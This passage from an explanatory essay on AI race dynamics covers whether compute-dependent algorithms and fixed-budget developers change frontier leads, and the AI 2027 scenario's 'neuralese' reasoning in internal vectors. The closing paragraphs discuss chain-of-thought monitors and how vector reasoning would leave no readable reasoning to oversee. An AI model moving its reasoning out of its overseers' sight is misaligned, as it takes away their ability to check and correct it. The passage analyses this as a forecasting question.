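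That makes a software explosion look less likely, because with fixed compute there would be less progress to sustain it. But Forethought considers the question open and points out that the same finding can support the opposite conclusion. If each level of compute makes new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, the past is a poor guide to what researchers will find at the next level. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might draw on methods that would not have been useful at 10²⁷.

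The lab with the largest training runs is likely to notice a scale-dependent method first, which helps its lead, but the method becomes harder to keep secret as everyone's compute grows. In Forethought's example, if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM about 100-fold, so a researcher with little skill could see its value. A rival with nearly as much compute as the leader would probably find such a method soon, but one with far less might not.

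### Will smaller developers eventually catch up?

Some theoretical work suggests that large leads in AI must eventually disappear, even when one developer keeps spending more than another. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* builds on an earlier argument that "meek" models, trained on a fixed budget, will inherit the earth. A developer with a fixed budget still benefits from better chips and shared algorithms, so its effective compute grows by some factor S each year. A frontier lab also spends more every year, so its effective compute grows by a larger factor, F. If both start from C₀, the difference in their removable loss after t years is:

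ΔL = A(S^t C₀)^(−α) − A(F^t C₀)^(−α)

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap between them must eventually close, but it can widen for years first. Suppose that each year software improves threefold, hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and the frontier lab's effective compute grows 12.3-fold. With the transformer's slope of 0.093 from earlier experiments, the gap in loss widens for about five and a half years before it begins to narrow.

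At these rates, the frontier lab's lead in time never closes. The fixed-budget developer takes seven years to reach what the frontier lab reaches in four, and 14 years to reach what the frontier lab reaches in eight. The developer's loss eventually looks almost as good as the frontier lab's only because there is so little loss left to remove.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* therefore concludes that whether the gap between the two models closes depends on what people value. A programmer who wants reliable help with tasks of a fixed length will eventually find little difference between them, since neither can score above 100%, but one who wants an AI to take on ever longer projects will keep preferring the frontier model. For well-behaved measures without a maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. General capability scales like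 the ECI have no maximum and rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the gap on those scales keeps growing.

The model also assumes that everyone shares the same algorithms, so it can't show whether a secret method would give a lasting lead. The model applies better to a small company or a university than to Google DeepMind, which can raise its spending as its rivals raise theirs.

### Would reasoning in internal vectors be different?

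*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a useful test case in detail. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. In March 2027, OpenBrain's models begin to reason in internal vectors, or "neuralese", instead of text. Together with other breakthroughs, this greatly speeds up the company's research.

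In an ordinary chain of thought, the network turns the vector from its final layer into a single token, and the next pass begins from that token. Later passes can look back at stored results from earlier ones, but the final layer's results can reach the first layer only through the token. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each could carry up to 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. A model that feeds the vector directly into its first layer avoids this bottleneck.

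Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tested the idea in 2024 with a method called Coconut. They trained GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, to replace written steps with vectors. On a logic task that required planning, it scored 97.0%, against 77.5% with a written chain of thought. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it scored lower, 34.1% against 42.9%, but needed fewer steps.

Training is the main obstacle. When a model learns from text, it can process every token of a passage at once, because the text already contains all the earlier tokens. When it passes vectors from one step to the next, it has to finish each step before starting the next, which wastes much of the computing power of modern chips. *AI 2027* predicted that this tradeoff would improve by April 2027.

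No frontier lab has announced a model that reasons this way. OpenAI still relied on monitors that read the written chain of thought in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed that labs develop a successor to these monitors before going beyond a certain level of capability. Kaplan has acknowledged that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but they do this within a single pass and still write out longer reasoning as text. The scenario's date is still a few months away, so its prediction hasn't failed.

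If a lab did make the method work, the lead-time formula implies that the lab would stay a year ahead only if the method were worth about a 12-fold increase in compute. That is slightly more than reasoning training was worth. The lab would also have to keep rivals from reproducing the method. The basic idea has been public since 2024, and once other labs heard that it worked, they would know what to pursue.

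Distillation would help rivals less than it did with written reasoning. A network can't directly use the internal vectors of a network with different parameters, so even a rival that obtained them couldn't simply train its own model to imitate them. The rival could still train its model on the final answers, but it would have to develop the new kind of reasoning through its own training.

Safety concerns could also delay rivals. The method would leave no readable reasoning to monitor, so some labs might choose not to adopt it even after they understood it. A lab willing to give up that oversight could then stay ahead without keeping the method secret.
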